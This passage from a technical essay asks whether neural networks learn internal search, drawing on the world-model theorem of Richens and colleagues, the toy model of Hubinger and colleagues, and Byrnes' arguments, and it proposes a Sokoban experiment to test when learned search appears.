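The optimistic argument would be stronger if the task itself forced a network to learn one of the parts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something close to this in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent is given a goal, such as reaching a state, reaching several states in order, or achieving either of two such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

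They show that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out how its environment behaves. The observer offers the agent either-or goals and sees which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot is in a slippery corridor, and on one square the action "right" works four times in five. The robot must bet either that "right" will work more than k times in the next ten attempts from that square, or that it will work at most k times. With k = 7, the first bet wins 68% of the time, so a capable robot takes it. With k = 8, the first bet wins 38% of the time, so the robot switches to the second. The switch at 8 out of 10 shows that the probability is about 0.8. The robot never states this number, but it needs equivalent information to choose well.

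The theorem limits the error in each recovered probability:

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. For P = 0.8 and goals of depth 101, the error in P̂ is at most 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one with a failure rate of 90%. The bound is also 0.18 for a perfect agent with goals of depth 11, so an agent that is unreliable over long sequences of goals can reveal as much about P as one that is perfect over short ones.

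Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which made the guarantee useless. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that only has to reach its goal on the next move can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. The theorem also requires an agent that handles many different goals. In the five-square corridor with its one fixed reward, "always go right" is optimal but contains no information about what "left" does. Most systems that learned to plan, including DRC, were trained on one fixed objective, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

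The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that violate one or both assumptions, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model. The model recovered from an agent that chooses at random is less accurate.

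For learned search, the theorem's main limitation is that "contain" means only that a model is encoded in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state that they do not prove the agent uses this model to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, yet looking up an entry involves no prediction, evaluation or comparison. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the network has an evaluator or a selection mechanism, or whether any part of it could query the model. It supports the claim that general agents need the knowledge in a world model, but search also requires a way to use that knowledge.

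### What the designed loops supplied

An engineered system has help that a network on its own would lack, and this counts against the optimistic argument.

One kind of help is direct feedback for the world model. MuZero's loss corrects its model's wrong reward predictions, but a network trained only on the results of its actions gets no such correction. If it wrongly predicts that "right" leads backwards, but goes right anyway for some other reason, it gets the same reward as if it had predicted correctly.

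Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about objectives. A component trained to predict reward has to predict it well even where a bad prediction would still produce a good policy. An evaluator that emerges by itself is under no such pressure. DRC's evaluator, for example, follows its reward only roughly.

MuZero applies one dynamics function, with the same weights, to every imagined move, so what it learns from one move improves all the others. In a feed-forward network, each layer that performs the step needs its own copy, and correcting one copy doesn't correct the others. Recurrent networks avoid this problem, and so to some extent do language models that write out their reasoning, because they run all their weights again for every word. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make learned search more likely for a related reason, since a network that can store partial results has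 more time to finish a computation.

MuZero's search also gives the policy a better answer than its own to copy at every position. A network learning to search from reward alone gets one signal at the end of a long series of moves, most of which had nothing to do with how well it searched. Even the chess network Leela learned to look ahead from training targets produced by search.

### When search is worth learning

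A network that could learn to search might still have no reason to. Hubinger and colleagues describe the choice with a toy model. A task contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. It can spend bits on tuning a response to each situation, or on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation when the network runs. Building that search costs f(x), so each situation receives

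$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Tuning has to be shared among all the situations, but the search works in every one of them.

Suppose the budget P is 100 bits and a search that contributes x bits uses f(x) = x² of them. With four kinds of situation, the best x is 2, which raises the total from 25 bits to 26. With ten, the best x is 5, and the total rises from 10 to 12.5. With twenty, the whole budget should go into the search, which doubles the total from 5 to 10. Varied tasks therefore favour search, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that restricting the range of tasks an AI system trains on could make learned search less likely.

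This model describes the best design, but training may not find it. Suppose search also needs 50 bits of machinery that does nothing until it is complete. With ten kinds of situation, search is no longer worthwhile, because the best version gives 7.5 bits, compared with 10 for tuning alone. With twenty, search is better, giving 7.1 bits compared with 5. But a network with half the machinery gets only 3.75 bits, less than the 5 it would get with none. A larger N increases the advantage of a complete search, but a network still has to get worse before it reaches one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes questionable simplifications, and the 50-bit requirement added here is only an illustration.

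The benefit of search also shrinks as the policy improves. On most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, a policy trained with search played nearly as well when it acted without search. If a network already has such a policy, adding an internal search could improve its performance very little, so gradient descent would only weakly favor building one.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Those policies were good partly because they were trained with search, and a network without a planner doesn't get that training. Hamrick and colleagues' version without deep search scored less than half as much as the full system, and that gap is closer to what an unaided network could gain by learning to search. Learned search would have to compete with better heuristics, though, which may be easier to learn. In Sokoban, for example, the ResNet eventually almost caught up with DRC.

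When training uses far more computation than running the network, Hubinger and colleagues expect training to do most of the optimisation and leave the network with finely tuned heuristics. They predict that penalising a network for slow computation discourages search, while penalising it for having a long description encourages search. DRC still learned to take extra steps to plan, so a small penalty on time need not prevent search.

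### Published systems are a selected sample

Researchers mostly publish the combinations and repairs that worked, not the attempts they abandoned, so joining the parts probably looks easier than it was. MBPO's failures on a second benchmark, for example, got little attention for years.

The same selection affects the evidence for the optimistic argument. Researchers may be more likely to publish a paper about a network that plans than about one that solves its task with heuristics. DRC's success shows that gradient descent can assemble a planner unaided, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many networks researchers examined without finding a plan.

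The number of repairs engineers made is also a poor measure of how hard the problem is for gradient descent. Engineers change one setting, train for days and look at the result, so they can test perhaps a few hundred designs. Gradient descent makes millions of small changes, and the gradient gives a direction for each. It might easily correct a mismatch of scale between two internal parts, even one that took engineers years to notice, if the mismatch affects the loss.

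### Building the search in

Hubinger and colleagues suggest building search into the system instead of leaving it to gradient descent, so that training provides only the objective. They expect this to reduce the benefit of learning another search inside the network, because a stronger explicit search leaves less for an implicit one to add. They give TreeQN as an example of a network with built-in search, although they think a sufficiently expressive Q-network could learn a similar algorithm by itself.

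A built-in search could also make the objective easier to control, because designers could train a reward model directly and give it to a planner, as in several of the systems compared here. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a model is still unreliable in situations unlike its training data, so the system might still not pursue the intended goal.

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expects people to take this route to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). He expects engineers to write the learning and planning algorithms and leave the knowledge to training. The analogy in his title compares training to evolution, which produced brains that can plan, though nobody designed them. Byrnes thinks it unlikely that an automated search will do most of the design work and arrive at a learning algorithm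 that nobody understands, possibly with a hidden tree search inside.

He reasons that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are extremely complicated, such as an image classifier, which has to capture what trucks look like. Learning algorithms instead take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few general principles. MuZero fits this division well, with a one-line selection rule and a learned model of millions of weights. Disco57, a learning rule that a machine discovered, is a partial counterexample, although people designed the framework in which the machine looked for it.

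Byrnes also argues that a search found by training would run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, so if it needs to sort a list or store items in memory, training might build a clumsy version out of matrix multiplications, even though the chip can do both much faster in other ways. He allows an exception for algorithms that fit the network's operations. DRC's search appears to be one, because a small filter is good at extending a route by one square. A tree of positions with visit counts would fit much worse, so his argument applies more strongly to that kind of search.

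Byrnes considers his argument weakest for the case in which training produces a network that knows a great deal and can also keep learning while it runs. He doubts that training would produce such a network, partly because the two abilities compete. If a network is trained to read a biology textbook and answer questions, it can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing the answers, and the more it knows at the start, the less reward there is for learning. A strong policy and a search compete in the same way. Byrnes also thinks that developers with a training method good enough to build such knowledge would keep running it while the system was in use.

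His claim is about how people will build very capable systems, so DRC does not refute it. Training can produce a planner on its own in a suitable network, but developers who want a planner may still find it easier to write one. His argument is less reassuring when developers don't want a planner and never check whether their network contains one.

### An experiment that would discriminate

The two arguments make different predictions about what happens when a network gets some of the parts in advance. An experiment could train the same network on the same task several times, with none, some or all of the parts trained beforehand, and record when search appears. Published systems resemble several of these conditions, but they differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison:

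| Parts trained beforehand | Nearest published result |
|---|---|
| None | DRC learned to plan in Sokoban |
| World model only | Thinker's agent, with a memory but without value estimates or search statistics, failed to learn to plan |
| World model and evaluator | RP1 learned to revise plans, in a loop that its designers wrote |
| World model, evaluator and selection | MCTSnets learned all their networks from a longer search's moves, in a loop that its designers wrote |

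The case where a system has a world model and an evaluator has been hard to study. Sommer and Schilling say that learning an explicit planner on top of a separately trained world model is an open problem, because earlier systems kept hand-written update rules, imitated a conventional planner or optimised only the next action. RP1 still doesn't fully cover this case, because its designers wrote the loop and supplied the gradient.

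Sokoban would be a good first task because researchers already know how to recognise a plan there. The network could be a DRC, trained beforehand to predict the next board from an action, to estimate the value of a board, or both. In the last condition, it could also learn to copy an engineered search's choices. Every version would then train on the ordinary model-free loss, with no planner attached. Some runs should keep a small prediction loss during this stage, since the network may otherwise lose what it learned, and others should not.

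A speed-up in learning to search could come from better features instead of a usable model. A control would give another network the same amount of prior training on a false version of the game, in which the player pulls boxes instead of pushing them. That network would also learn to predict boards, but its predictions about moving boxes would be wrong for the real game. If it then learned to search as quickly as the network with the true model, the speed-up would not depend on the model being correct.

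The researchers would save a copy of the network every million steps and test it for search. They would check whether probes can read a plan from the network, whether extra thinking time improves the plan and whether editing it changes the moves. A network could pass these tests by forming one plan without comparing it with others, so the levels should include pairs of competing routes. The researchers would conclude that the network searches only if it represents both routes for a while and then chooses between them using something that predicts their results.

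The most informative result would be how the benefits of the parts combine. Suppose search appears after 40 million steps without any prior training, after 30 million with the world model and after 32 million with the evaluator. If the parts help independently, search should appear after about 22 million steps with both, which would fit the optimistic argument. If neither part helps alone but search appears after 5 million steps with both, the parts depend on each other, as in the pessimistic argument. If search appears only in the networks that started with everything, the gap may be too wide for gradient descent to cross in that setting.

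A DRC is already known to find a plan in this game, so a fair test would also need a network without the spatial layout, such as the LSTM that gained nothing from extra thinking time, and a feed-forward network that can't reuse its weights. Varying the number of training levels would test Hubinger and colleagues' claim that diversity favours search. The researchers should run each condition from many random starts and report every run, including those in which nothing resembling a search appeared.

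A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. If a network that started with all the parts still failed to search, gradient descent might be unable to join them, or the prior training may have stored them in a form that the rest of the network could not use. Engineers could try to tell these apart by connecting the parts by hand in a copy of the failed network. If the copy then planned well, the parts were sound and training had failed to join them.
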